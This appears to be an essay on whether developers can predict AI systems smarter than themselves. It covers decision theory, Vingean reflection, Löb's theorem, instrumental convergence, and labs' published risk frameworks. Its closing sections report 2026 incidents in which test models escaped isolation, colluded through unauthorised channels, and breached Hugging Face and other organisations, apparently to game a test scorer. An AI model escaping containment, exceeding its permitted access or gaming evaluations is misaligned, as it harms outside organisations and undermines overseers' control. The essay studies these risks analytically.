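In March 2016, AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Lee predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1, but AlphaGo won 4–1. Its 37th move in the second game was so unusual that some professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake. The part of AlphaGo trained on human games estimated the chance of a human player choosing that move at about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo won that game, and Go players came to admire the move.

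In the fourth game, Lee found an unexpected move of his own, the 78th, and AlphaGo then began to make strange moves. They were bad, but people who had learned from move 37 to respect its odd choices had reason to suspect another deep plan. According to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, AlphaGo went wrong at move 79, but its evaluation of the position didn't reflect the mistake until around move 87. Within a few days, the program's surprising moves had included both brilliant ones and blunders.

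Later work on Go found a more serious gap between a strong record and reliable play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary to find weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo by luring it into blunders, even though human amateurs could beat the adversary. A forecast based on ordinary ratings would have been confident that KataGo would win, and wrong, because a rating describes how well a player does against the kinds of opponent it has met so far.

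People may be able to learn to predict a smarter agent better. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, studied AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself. They searched its internal representations for ideas that rarely appear in human games, and collected chess positions that illustrate them. Four grandmasters tried to find the best moves in some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's choices, and then tried to solve new positions based on the same ideas. All four did better on the new positions. Four players is a very small sample, and some of the improvement may have come from practice with the format. Still, the result suggests that people can learn to anticipate some of a stronger player's moves once someone has found good examples to teach them with. This is consistent with Vinge's Principle, which implies only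 that people can't predict all of the program's moves while it plays better than they do.

### When success can be predicted

To be confident that a system will succeed, we need to know its goal, have evidence that it is competent, and have a clear definition of success. Chess programs meet all of these conditions unusually well.

Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had written the criterion by which it ranked positions. Developers of current AI systems mostly train them on examples and feedback, and can't find a goal by reading the resulting program. Arbital suggests inferring an agent's goal from the results of its past actions, if there is a compact way to describe those results. That is reasonable, but agents with different goals can behave the same way in every test and differently after the launch.

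Evidence of an agent's competence comes from its past performance, but a new system that is more capable than any before it has performed only in tests. Its results there may not carry over to its dealings with people and organisations after the launch. Some of them may look for its weaknesses, as Wang and colleagues looked for KataGo's.

The rules of chess define success completely, so how a player achieves checkmate makes no difference to the result. Outside games, the way a goal is achieved usually matters a great deal. Soares and Fallenstein describe an experiment in which an automated search tried to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The search found a design that used the tracks on a circuit board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. An engineer could have predicted that a good enough search would produce an oscillating signal without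 predicting that the design would use a radio.

The launch example shows how much depends on the goal. Suppose the system has the goal its developer intended with probability $g$, and achieves whatever goal it has with probability $c$. If it achieves the intended goal, the result is worth +10. If it achieves some other goal, it does serious harm, worth −30. If it achieves nothing, the result is 0, the same as waiting. The expected utility of launching is then

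$$c\,[10g - 30(1-g)] = c\,(40g - 30)$$

With $g$ = 0.875 this is 5$c$, which equals the original 5 when the system is sure to succeed. With $g$ = 0.7 it is −2$c$. Greater competence makes launching more attractive when $g$ is above 0.75 and less attractive when it is below. So the developer can't decide whether to launch from the system's competence alone.

### When the goal is unknown

This calculation assumes that a system with any unintended goal would do serious harm if it succeeded. The main argument for this assumption is instrumental convergence, the idea that the same means are useful for many different goals.

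Arbital introduces this idea with a story about people who find an enormous alien machine. They don't know what it is for, but they recognise metal pipes that keep their shape and superconducting cables that carry power efficiently. They can infer that intelligent beings built the machine and that it uses a lot of energy. Someone in this position can be more confident about an agent's methods than about its purpose. Soares and Fallenstein apply this to AI. They write that nearly any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, so a superintelligent system (one that surpasses the best human minds in practically every field) would by default have an incentive to take resources that people are using. They add that most goals would also give it reasons to deceive its operators and resist correction.

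If this is right, the developer can predict something important without knowing the system's goal. But the story about the machine isn't enough to support the argument about AI. The discoverers can see that an existing machine handles large amounts of energy, while the developer has to predict whether a system will acquire resources it doesn't yet have. That depends on what the system would have to give up to get them and on whether its goal requires them. A system whose only goal is to finish a short task may gain nothing from a second data centre.

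In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested the idea with ordinary decision theory by asking what a rational agent would tend to choose if its desires were picked at random. He found that the agent would tend to leave less to chance, keep its present desires and leave more options open later. He found no general tendency for the agent to acquire resources or improve itself, and concluded that the argument gives at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe. Developers don't pick goals at random, and their training may make harmful strategies more or less likely than Gallow's model implies. In the launch table, −30 is therefore a possible value for an unintended goal, but the developer would need a specific reason to assign it to every unintended goal.

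### Trusting a successor without predicting it

A developer who can't list a system's actions might still be able to establish something true of all of them. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, studied this problem in its purest form, in which an AI system decides whether to build a more intelligent successor. They call the reasoning involved Vingean reflection. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the aim as being able to trust that one's future self will apply its intelligence to one's goals, without being able to predict precisely what it will do. People do this all the time, as when someone visiting a new city plans the route but not each step.

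Arbital's *Vingean reflection* gives a simpler case. A chess player who decides to think for another minute can't know in advance what those thoughts will be, or there would be no need to think them, but must expect them to be aimed at winning.

The usual theory of rational choice is poorly suited to such cases. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, includes their argument that expected utility maximisation does not reflect the limits on predicting a smarter successor. Demski and Garrabrant trace the difficulty to logical omniscience, the assumption that an agent knows every consequence of what it knows. If such an agent knows that its future self will act rationally, it also knows exactly what that self will do. Backward induction, which starts from the last decision and works back to the first, likewise requires a plan for every contingency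 before the first choice.

Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection*, therefore turned to agents that reason by formal proof, while accepting that real agents are unlikely to rely on proofs alone. Suppose an agent will approve a successor only if it can prove that everything the successor does is safe. It can't check the actions one by one, so it designs the successor to act only when it has found a proof of safety. Writing □ for "there is a proof that", the agent knows

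$$\text{for every action } a:\quad \text{the successor does } a \;\rightarrow\; \Box\,\text{Safe}(a)$$

This covers every action without naming any of them. But the agent still has to get from "there is a proof that $a$ is safe" to "$a$ is safe". If the successor uses the same logic as the agent, this means trusting the agent's own logic, which seems harmless. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules it out:

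$$\Box(\Box P \rightarrow P) \rightarrow \Box P$$

If a logic can prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true", it can prove $P$. An agent that trusted every proof of safety it could produce could therefore prove every action safe, including the dangerous ones.

The theorem follows from Kurt Gödel's result that a consistent logic of sufficient strength can't prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose the logic proves "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true". Now add the assumption that $P$ is false.
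2. The enlarged logic can prove that $P$ isn't provable in the original one. This amounts to proving that the enlarged logic is consistent.
3. By Gödel's result, only an inconsistent logic can prove its own consistency. So the assumption that $P$ is false leads to a contradiction, and the original logic proves $P$.

MIRI's researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. An agent can get past it by trusting only successors with a weaker logic than its own, but then each generation can prove less than the one before. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) found technical ways to avoid the obstacle but acknowledged that these only partly addressed the underlying puzzle. Attempts to make an agent more trusting can also go too far. An agent that trusts its future selves without good reason may put off a task because it expects a later self to do it. Each later self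 reasons the same way, so the task never gets done.

The obstacle also affects an agent's trust in its past self. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a set of notes from a MIRI workshop, describes an agent that proves a difficult statement and writes it in a notebook. When the agent reads the entry a week later, it can infer that it once found a proof, but it can't conclude that the statement is true, so it has to prove it again.

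*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) argues that the problem affects far more than agents that use formal proofs, even though people normally believe their own notes. The paper finds that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences about its own reasoning. One of these logics underlies the economists' model in which each person learns only which group of states of the world contains the true one. The paper proposes two alternative logics that avoid the problem.

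Agents that reason with probabilities may also avoid the Löbian obstacle, because Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) build on this in *Understanding Trust*. They say that one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. Suppose an agent knows the rule it will use to make a later decision but not which action the rule will select. Their main result is that, under five assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers to alter that decision in advance.

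The assumptions are demanding. One limits each modification to a single future response. Another requires the agent's estimate of the value of its later choice to be at least as high as it would be if the agent knew what that choice was. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing the move, and concede that this assumption almost violates the principle they set out to respect. They present their theorems as preliminary sketches that are still far from offering much practical advice.

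A developer deciding whether to launch an AI faces a harder problem than the agents in these models, which understand their successors' decision rules exactly and often share their goals. Soares and Fallenstein compare verifying a military drone with verifying an artificial general. They think existing methods could ensure that the drone obeyed certain rules of engagement. Verifying the general would be a different kind of problem, because it would run an entire war and might devise strategies that nobody expected.

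### Claims that prediction is impossible in principle

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in *Unpredictability of AI* (2020) that people can't precisely and consistently predict what a smarter system will do, even if they know its final goals. He reasons that a person who could predict all of a superintelligent system's decisions could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as intelligent as the system. But a superintelligent system is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can predict all its decisions.

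Yampolskiy's argument restates Vinge's Principle as a proof, and it has the same exceptions. Someone can predict a system by running a copy of it without becoming as intelligent as the system. The argument also rules out only perfect prediction of every decision. Yampolskiy accepts that people may be able to predict better than chance, but his argument doesn't show how much better, so it is consistent with a developer predicting anywhere from almost none to nearly all of what the system does.

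Other arguments come from computability theory, the study of what computer programs can and can't work out. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program would eventually stop when run on that input. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) use this to argue that nobody can build a perfect detector of harmful AI. Suppose such a detector existed. Take any harmless program and add an instruction at the end to do something harmful. The new program does harm if and only if the original one stops. The detector could therefore determine whether any harmless program stops, which Turing's proof rules out. A theorem published by Henry Rice in 1953 extends the result to every question about what programs compute, except those with the same answer for all programs.

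These proofs establish that no single method gives the right answer for all programs, but a particular program may still be predictable. For example, the author of a chess program that must return a legal move within three minutes can prove that it will stop. Engineers routinely prove useful facts about specific programs, and they can write programs in ways that make such proofs easier. A cautious developer could refuse to launch any system without a proof of safety. Turing's theorem implies that this developer would reject some safe systems, but not that they would ever launch a dangerous one.

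The proofs also apply to programs regardless of their intelligence, including word processors, which companies release without being able to answer every question about them. And they assume a computer with unlimited memory. A real machine has a finite number of possible configurations, so someone could in principle check them all, although for any large program this would take far longer than anyone could wait. A developer's practical difficulty is therefore mostly the amount of computation required, as it was for the person reproducing Deep Blue's calculations on paper.

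A proof of safety also needs an exact statement of what to prove, such as "the program stops within three minutes." "The system does no serious harm" is too vague to prove until the developer defines harm in terms that apply to whatever the system might do, including things she has never thought of.

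## Whether a short list of broad outcomes is enough

It is easy to write a definition that covers things nobody has thought of if the definition can be vague. For example, after a launch, people either keep control of what happens or they don't, whatever the system does and whatever the developer has overlooked. A developer can therefore write a complete list with only these two outcomes, even with unawareness and Vingean uncertainty about a smarter agent's actions.

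In the launch example, this reply changes only the column headings:

| | People would keep control if launched (probability 0.875) | People would not keep control if launched (probability 0.125) |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | +10 | −30 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 |

The expected utility of launching is still 5, and nothing the developer discovers later can fall outside the two columns.

### Savage's small worlds

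Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (second edition, 1972) allows tables as coarse as this. Savage calls whatever the person is concerned about "the world" and lets the person decide how much it includes. Suppose one of a dozen eggs is brown. Someone who cares only about the brown egg needs two states, rotten and good. Someone who cares about the whole dozen needs 2¹² = 4,096 states, and the brown egg is rotten in half of them. The two-state table still covers all 4,096 possibilities. Savage says a smaller world comes from a larger one by neglecting some distinctions between states, not by ignoring some states outright.

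Savage also explains why people need small worlds. Taken literally, the proverb "Look before you leap" would require a person to choose a single plan for the rest of their life, covering every contingency in detail. He calls this utterly ridiculous because it is far beyond human ability, and adds that nobody could even plan a picnic or play chess that way. *Making decisions in large worlds* uses the proverb to define a small world as one where it is always feasible to look before you leap.

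Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, reports Savage as saying that it would be "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply his theory outside a small world. In the original passage, Savage uses those words only for carrying the proverb "look before you leap" to extremes, and he goes on to defend the proverb as the proper subject of his theory. So the theory can still apply to a decision as large as a launch, provided the developer can find a suitable small world for it.

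She also needs a number for each broad entry. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, describe how to get one. Even a guaranteed prize of $1 million is really a gamble, because illness, a lawsuit or a market crash could follow. Expected utility theory can still treat it as one outcome if its utility is the average over everything that might follow. For a broad outcome $C$ made up of cases $c_1, c_2, \ldots$, this is

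$$U(C) = \sum_i P(c_i \mid C)\,U(c_i)$$

When every entry meets this condition, the short table and the fully detailed one give the same expected utility.

Some other decision rules don't allow this. Thoma and Weisberg criticize risk-weighted expected utility, the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, which lets cautious people give less weight to their chances of doing better than the worst outcome. If a gamble has equally likely utilities of 0, 1 and 2, a cautious person who squares the probability of each improvement values it at (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9. If we merge the 0 and the 1 into one outcome, its risk-weighted average is 1/4, and the whole gamble is now worth 1/4 + (1/3)² × 7/4 = 4/9. The value changed even though we used the theory's own method to value the merged outcome. Maximin has a similar problem. If the −30 in the launch table is an average of harms ranging from −10 to −100, maximin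 uses −30 as the worst outcome when it should use −100.

### Whether every discovery is a refinement

Savage's method requires a list of possible states that leaves nothing out, and *Rationality, decisions and large worlds*, a thesis on his theory, treats an incomplete list as incompatible with it. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, Chloé de Canson (2024) argues that a person's list is always exhaustive if we write it out properly.

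In de Canson's example, someone who has never heard of short stories receives a wrapped book and wonders whether it is a novel or a collection of poems. They never thought that the book had to be one or the other, so their list of possibilities already had a third entry, "other". Learning about short stories splits that entry into "stories" and "something else still", although it looks like an expansion because a book of stories is neither a novel nor poems. De Canson concludes that all awareness growth is refinement, in which people learn to tell apart cases they used to lump together. If so, orthodox Bayesianism, which keeps a fixed set of possibilities and updates their probabilities on new evidence, could accommodate awareness growth without amendment.

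Many philosophers have thought an entry like "other" defective, because nobody can have a basis for assigning it a probability without knowing what it contains. De Canson replies that people often know something useful about it. If the giver loves experimental literature, the recipient has good reason to expect something other than a novel or poems. Physicists who know how many theories their predecessors abandoned may reasonably doubt that the correct one is on their own list. A named possibility can also be just as hard to assess, as supersymmetry is for someone with no training in physics.

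Steele and Stefánsson, the philosophers who gave the example of the moth and the prickly pear, insist that some growth in awareness is genuine expansion. They accept abstract entries, which they say wiser people often use, but reject an entry that stands for literally everything else. To make sense of "all the other ways the world might be", a person would presumably need to grasp the complete set of possibilities and subtract the ones they can name, and nobody with limited awareness has that set. An outside modeller could add the entry on the person's behalf, with a probability of zero, but Steele and Stefánsson see no use for it in studying how that person should reason. They also want their model to describe people who don't suspect that anything is missing. For people who do suspect it, they allow a more modest catch-all that covers whatever the person thinks they may have left out.

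De Canson, in *On Algebra Relativisation*, replies with the example of a film-goer who can name only two genres, thrillers and comedies. If her model includes only those two possibilities, their probabilities add up to 1, and according to expected utility theory, she should bet her life that the film is one or the other. This is absurd, because being unable to name a third genre is different from believing that there isn't one. Only someone certain that no other genre could exist would be right, given their beliefs, to accept the bet.

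If a developer has any doubt about her list, de Canson's argument seems the stronger one. The worry about grasping the complete set is also less pressing for "people would not keep control". Anyone who understands what it means for people to keep control can understand what it means for them not to, just as anyone who understands "it will rain" understands "it won't rain".

So the two-entry list is exhaustive, and whatever the developer discovers will refine it. But de Canson's argument is about probabilities, and the launch table also needs utilities. Knowing which broad outcome will occur doesn't settle how good it will be, just as someone who is sure that the book is "other" still doesn't know whether they will enjoy it.

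### Splitting "people keep control"

Suppose the developer entered +10 because she was picturing a future in which elected governments oversee the system and most people benefit. A colleague points out that "people" could mean a small group who use the system to rule everyone else. People keep control in that future too. The developer gives it a probability of 0.25 and a utility of −20, which leaves 0.625 for the future she had pictured:

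$$EU(\text{launch}) = 0.625 \times 10 + 0.25 \times (-20) + 0.125 \times (-30) = -2.5$$

She should now wait. The list was complete before the colleague spoke, and the probability that people keep control is still 0.875. But the average utility of the futures in which they keep it has fallen from 10 to about 1.4.

She then realises that other people might remove the group from power within a few years. She gives this a probability of 0.2 and a utility of −5, which leaves a probability of 0.05 for permanent rule, with a utility of −20. The expected utility of launching becomes 6.25 − 1 − 1 − 3.75 = 0.5, so launching is the better option again.

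| Cases distinguished under "people keep control" | Average utility of the entry | Expected utility of launching | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10 | 5 | Launch |
| Two | 1.4 | −2.5 | Wait |
| Three | 4.9 | 0.5 | Launch |

The third answer may not be final. The developer could also split the other column, and the zeros for waiting are themselves averages over futures that might include a competitor launching a worse system.

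We can work out how much the missing cases would have to matter. Suppose that people keep control. Let $q$ be the probability that what happens is something the developer hasn't pictured, $k$ the average utility of the cases she has pictured, and $m$ the average utility of the rest. The entry should then be

$$(1-q)\,k + q\,m = k - q\,(k-m)$$

Launching beats waiting only if this exceeds 3.75/0.875, or about 4.3. With $k$ = 10, waiting is better once $q(10-m)$ exceeds about 5.7. The colleague's case had $q$ ≈ 0.29 and $m$ = −20, which gives 8.6. If the missing cases had a 1% chance, their average utility would have to be below about −560 for waiting to be better.

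Developers can look for such cases before they decide. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) argues that pausing to refine one's values has positive expected utility under quite general conditions. For instance, suppose the developer in the launch example thinks that a closer look at "people keep control" is equally likely to raise its utility to 18 or lower it to 2. The expected utility of launching would be 12 or −2. If she decides now, she launches and expects 5, the average of the two. If she looks first, she can launch in the good case and wait in the bad one, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 0 = 6. The closer look is worthwhile if the utility lost in making it is less than 1. But it can reveal only cases that someone is able to think of.

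### When the system has options nobody imagined

Some of the missing cases will come from the system's own choices. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes an agent as cognitively uncontainable when an observer can't hold all of its possible actions in mind, so that it may do something the observer never considered. The classic cause is superior intelligence, as with Deep Blue's moves. But the article points out that a system less capable than people overall could also surprise them, by searching strategies that people have difficulty exploring. It suggests that most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things fit this description.

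Even when a system's task is simple, people may not be able to foresee everything it might do. Arbital gives the hypothetical example of a tic-tac-toe program that turns its transistors into a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent.

In the strong form of cognitive uncontainability, the agent relies on facts that the observer doesn't know, so the observer wouldn't recognise its strategy as a good one even after seeing it. Arbital's example is someone in the 11th century who wants a cooler house. This person could understand a plan to run river water over nearby surfaces, but not a sketch of an air conditioner. *Strong uncontainability* sets the same example in the 10th century and adds that even with an exact blueprint, the person would have no reason to expect the device to work until someone explained how pressure affects temperature and how electricity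 can drive a compressor.

Savage offers a partial solution. He considers a cook who doesn't know whether one rotten egg would spoil a six-egg omelette, and doubles the number of states so that the egg would spoil the omelette in half of them. The householder could likewise add states in which the device cools the house and states in which it doesn't. They would then be aware that it might cool the house, but would probably think this very unlikely. Showing people a strategy of this kind makes them aware of it but doesn't correct their mistaken belief that it would fail.

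How often people would face the strong form depends on the domain. *Strong uncontainability* gives the example of human psychology, which is complicated and poorly understood, and where discoveries about how to exploit people have often been surprising. Chemists, by contrast, understand their subject well enough to be confident that no agent, however clever, could turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. A developer can therefore rule out some outcomes altogether. But whether people keep control of a system depends partly on whether it can manipulate them, and she has much less basis for setting limits on that.

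An overlooked option affects a decision-maker's table differently depending on whose option it is. The conservationist's table lacked a row because she hadn't thought of a targeted chemical. She lost the chance to choose it, but what she had written about the moth could still have been correct. Each option of the system's that the developer hasn't thought of leaves states out of her table, because she doesn't control the system's behaviour, which partly determines the outcome of launching.

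These states multiply quickly. Suppose the system will face three situations and the developer knows of two possible responses to each. The system can then behave in 2³ = 8 ways. If every situation also has a third possible response that she doesn't know of, there are 3³ = 27 ways, and she has missed 19. Each of the 27 falls under one of her two broad headings, but she chose the numbers +10 and −30 with only eight in mind.

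### Known and unknown goals

The missing cases may not matter if the developer knows the system's goal. Someone who has bet on a chess program cares only whether it wins, whatever moves it makes.

Outside games, the broad outcome rarely captures all of the value, though it may capture most of it. "The house is cool" describes the main benefit of an air conditioner, however the machine works. But for much of the 20th century, manufacturers filled air conditioners with chemicals that damaged the ozone layer when they leaked. A householder who compared only cool rooms with hot ones would have missed that damage.

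Suppose the developer knows the system's goal and has good reason to think that, whatever methods it chooses, the utility of "people keep control" will stay between 8 and 10. The expected utility of launching is then between 3.25 and 5, so she can launch without knowing which methods the system will use.

Now suppose she doesn't know the goal. People might keep the power to switch the system off but rely on its advice, which could serve a purpose they know nothing about. If "people keep control" could be worth anything from −20 to 10, the expected utility of launching is between −21.25 and 5, so she can no longer decide whether to launch from the broad outcome alone.

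A developer who can't establish the system's goal could try to limit its options. *Strong uncontainability* raises but doesn't settle the question of whether a sandbox (a computing environment with few connections to the outside) could leave an AI with no interesting options. It also asks whether the highest reasonable confidence in such containment would be closer to 20% or 80%.

A broad list is good enough when no plausible way of splitting its entries would change which option is best. For each entry $C$, the possible error is the probability of the entry, times the chance that what happens within it is an unpictured case, times the difference in average utility between the pictured and unpictured cases:

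$$P(C)\; q_C\; |k_C - m_C|$$

Such errors won't reverse the decision to launch if, across the entries for both launching and waiting, they add up to less than 5, the difference in expected utility between the two options. This assumes that discovering a new case wouldn't also change the probabilities of the broad entries. The developer needs reason to think that the missing cases are improbable or not very different from the ones she has pictured, but she doesn't need to know what they are.

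Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, likewise ask when a limited picture of the world is adequate for a *given* decision. A list of outcomes that is too coarse for choosing between launching and waiting may be adequate for choosing between launching on Monday and on Tuesday, because almost everything missing from it would affect both options equally.

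## What developers' lists of risks covered and missed

AI companies already list broad possible outcomes before they release a system, and some of the lists are old enough to compare with what has happened since. OpenAI and Anthropic publish theirs as safety policies. The European Union gives every developer the same starting list in a code of practice and asks each to extend it.

### How a risk gets onto a list

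OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each category, OpenAI compares its models with two thresholds, High and Critical. According to The Decoder, a danger must meet five conditions to be relevant: it must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

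The second condition excludes any danger that nobody knows how to measure. OpenAI puts some of these in a separate group called Research Categories, which includes autonomous replication, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) and bypassing safety mechanisms. The first version of the framework, from December 2023, also covered dangers not yet identified. Under the heading "unknown unknowns", OpenAI admitted that its list was almost certainly not exhaustive and promised to keep looking for new categories. In the 2025 version, OpenAI identifies new categories through a general risk assessment that draws on its own research and on outside experts.

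Developers can also remove risks from their lists. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI would stop specifically testing how persuasive its models were, although recent ones had already reached "medium" risk. A year later, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* included harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) explained that this framework shows how its practices meet new legal requirements in California and the EU, and that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. OpenAI was aware of persuasion the whole time, so a risk's absence from a published list is weak evidence that nobody at the company had thought of it.

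Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, sets four capability thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one for the automation of research, for now mainly AI research. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months that covers at least these threats and gives its criteria for choosing which threats to assess. It can therefore add a new threat in a single report without changing the policy. Staff experts draft the report, colleagues look for gaps in it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it.

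Anthropic has no threshold for unnamed threats, but its threshold for AI research partly serves that purpose. One reason Anthropic gave for adding an earlier version in 2024 was that AI that speeds up AI development could bring unpredictable advances faster than the company could evaluate the risks. Reaching the threshold is a warning that unlisted dangers may be coming, but it doesn't identify them.

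One of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is "Threat modeling is sufficient", which is a claim about how complete its list of threats is. Anthropic gives this claim about two pages, and gives about twelve to the claim that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about. Unknown misalignment is a catch-all within a category Anthropic has already listed, so the company can look for signs of it and judge how likely it is. It is harder to show that threat modelling is sufficient, because the evidence against it would be a threat nobody has modelled. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside assessment, welcomes the transparency of Risk Reports but points out that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

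The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, does the most to cover risks not yet named. Developers who sign its safety chapter must consider four specified risks. They must also compile their own longer list, starting from types as broad as "risks to society as a whole" and taking into account serious incidents and near misses, including those involving similar models. They then write scenarios for each risk they identify. Almost nothing could fall outside the broad types, so the list is exhaustive in de Canson's sense. The scenarios are an attempt to refine it in advance, and how far they do so depends on what their writers can imagine.

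| Risk | OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | EU Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Tracked | Two thresholds | Specified |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | No threshold | Specified |
| AI speeding up AI research | Tracked | Threshold | Part of loss of control |
| AI evading its developers' control | Research Categories | Threshold for misaligned systems | Specified |
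| Manipulation of people | Dropped | No threshold | Specified |

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the attack had come from its own models, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the attack involved tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend.

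OpenAI had been testing the hacking abilities of several models under reduced safeguards. The models communicated through unauthorised channels, gained access to the internet and entered other organisations' systems. OpenAI later attributed the incident mainly to a research model that it used only internally. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, concluded in an August report that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. On either account, they were pursuing the task OpenAI had given them by means it hadn't intended.

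In August, OpenAI said it had paused some of its training for two weeks and was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing framework's thresholds. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research as well as for internal and external deployment, beginning with containing models in sandboxes.

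At the level of broad categories, OpenAI's list already covered this kind of event. OpenAI had tracked cybersecurity since 2023. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) described the updated framework as covering models that might escape human control, and reported that experts had praised its stronger emphasis on autonomous replication and evading safeguards. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published on May 28, before the intrusion, also included loss of control. So the event wasn't an expansion, which would have required a possibility incompatible with everything on the list.

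The refinement reading fits better because the framework treats hacking ability and the evasion of safeguards as separate categories, and the intrusion combined them. OpenAI's description of the second category includes a model that colludes with the models overseeing it, which differs from a large group of agents taking the same test and cooperating to attack an outside company. METR counted about 700 participants out of roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another. Schipper's warning that people can have every piece of a thought without connecting them applies here.

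But OpenAI may have made the connection and judged the result unlikely. It ran the tests in an isolated environment, and one reason to isolate an agent is to keep it from escaping. The published framework gives no probability for an escape during testing, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI did so. An internal risk assessment from the spring of 2026 might show this.

By July, OpenAI also had evidence from its own systems. It acknowledged in its technical report that agents had used shared software in unexpected ways to communicate with one another in May, and had compromised that software in early July, causing an outage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the report as showing that OpenAI had missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The word "unexpected" suggests that OpenAI was unaware of the possibility in May. By the weekend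 of the intrusion, someone at the company could have added it to the list of risks without further evidence. On Steele and Stefánsson's definition, that person was aware of the possibility, whatever the people in charge of the tests had in mind. The formal models assign awareness to one person at a time, but a company's awareness depends on whether a fact reaches the people making the decision.

The intrusion also shows that the launch table leaves out the risk of testing. OpenAI hadn't released the model, but it had started running a system that turned out to affect the world, which counts as a launch. The table values waiting at 0, but a developer who waits will usually go on testing. If the tests have a 2% chance of doing harm worth −30, waiting is worth −0.6. The developer should then add a third option to the table, not running the system at all, which is still worth 0.

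### Breaches during Anthropic's tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during evaluations (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that three models had breached three organisations during evaluations that Anthropic had misconfigured, and that the earliest cases dated from April.

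Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on April 2. Anthropic's record of all later changes shows that by July it had redefined two thresholds but had not added or removed any categories. None of the four categories in force when the breaches began concerned cyberattacks. The closest, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, covers deliberate or inadvertent sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. Breaking into three organisations by mistake during a test falls far short of that threshold.

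The breaches were not an expansion, even though this list doesn't cover them. Anthropic's policy covers only catastrophic risks, and the company states in it that it considers other risks important too. Anthropic had certainly thought about hacking, because in the 2024 version of the policy it named cyber operations as a capability it would study, though it set no threshold for them. A list with a minimum level of severity omits smaller harms on purpose, so an observer has to know what else the company considered to tell a deliberate omission from an oversight.

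Anthropic may have overlooked a much more ordinary possibility, that a misconfigured evaluation would leave its designers wrong about the environment in which the system was running. Engineers know that configurations can be wrong, so someone may have considered this too and thought it unlikely. Neither the policy nor the news reports show whether anyone asked, before the tests, what these models would do if the isolation failed.

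The severity limit also affects what developers learn from such events. OpenAI's intrusion fell far below the company's definition of severe harm, but it was informative about severe risks because it showed what agents might do with the same abilities and a more valuable target. The EU Code's requirement to consider near misses addresses this. Anthropic's discovery is an example of the benefit, since the company announced its own breaches only after OpenAI had disclosed one.

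### A threshold that needed redefining

The clearest refinement of 2026, which didn't involve an accident, was to Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. The threshold had been on the company's list since 2024, and Anthropic spent much of 2026 working out what it meant.

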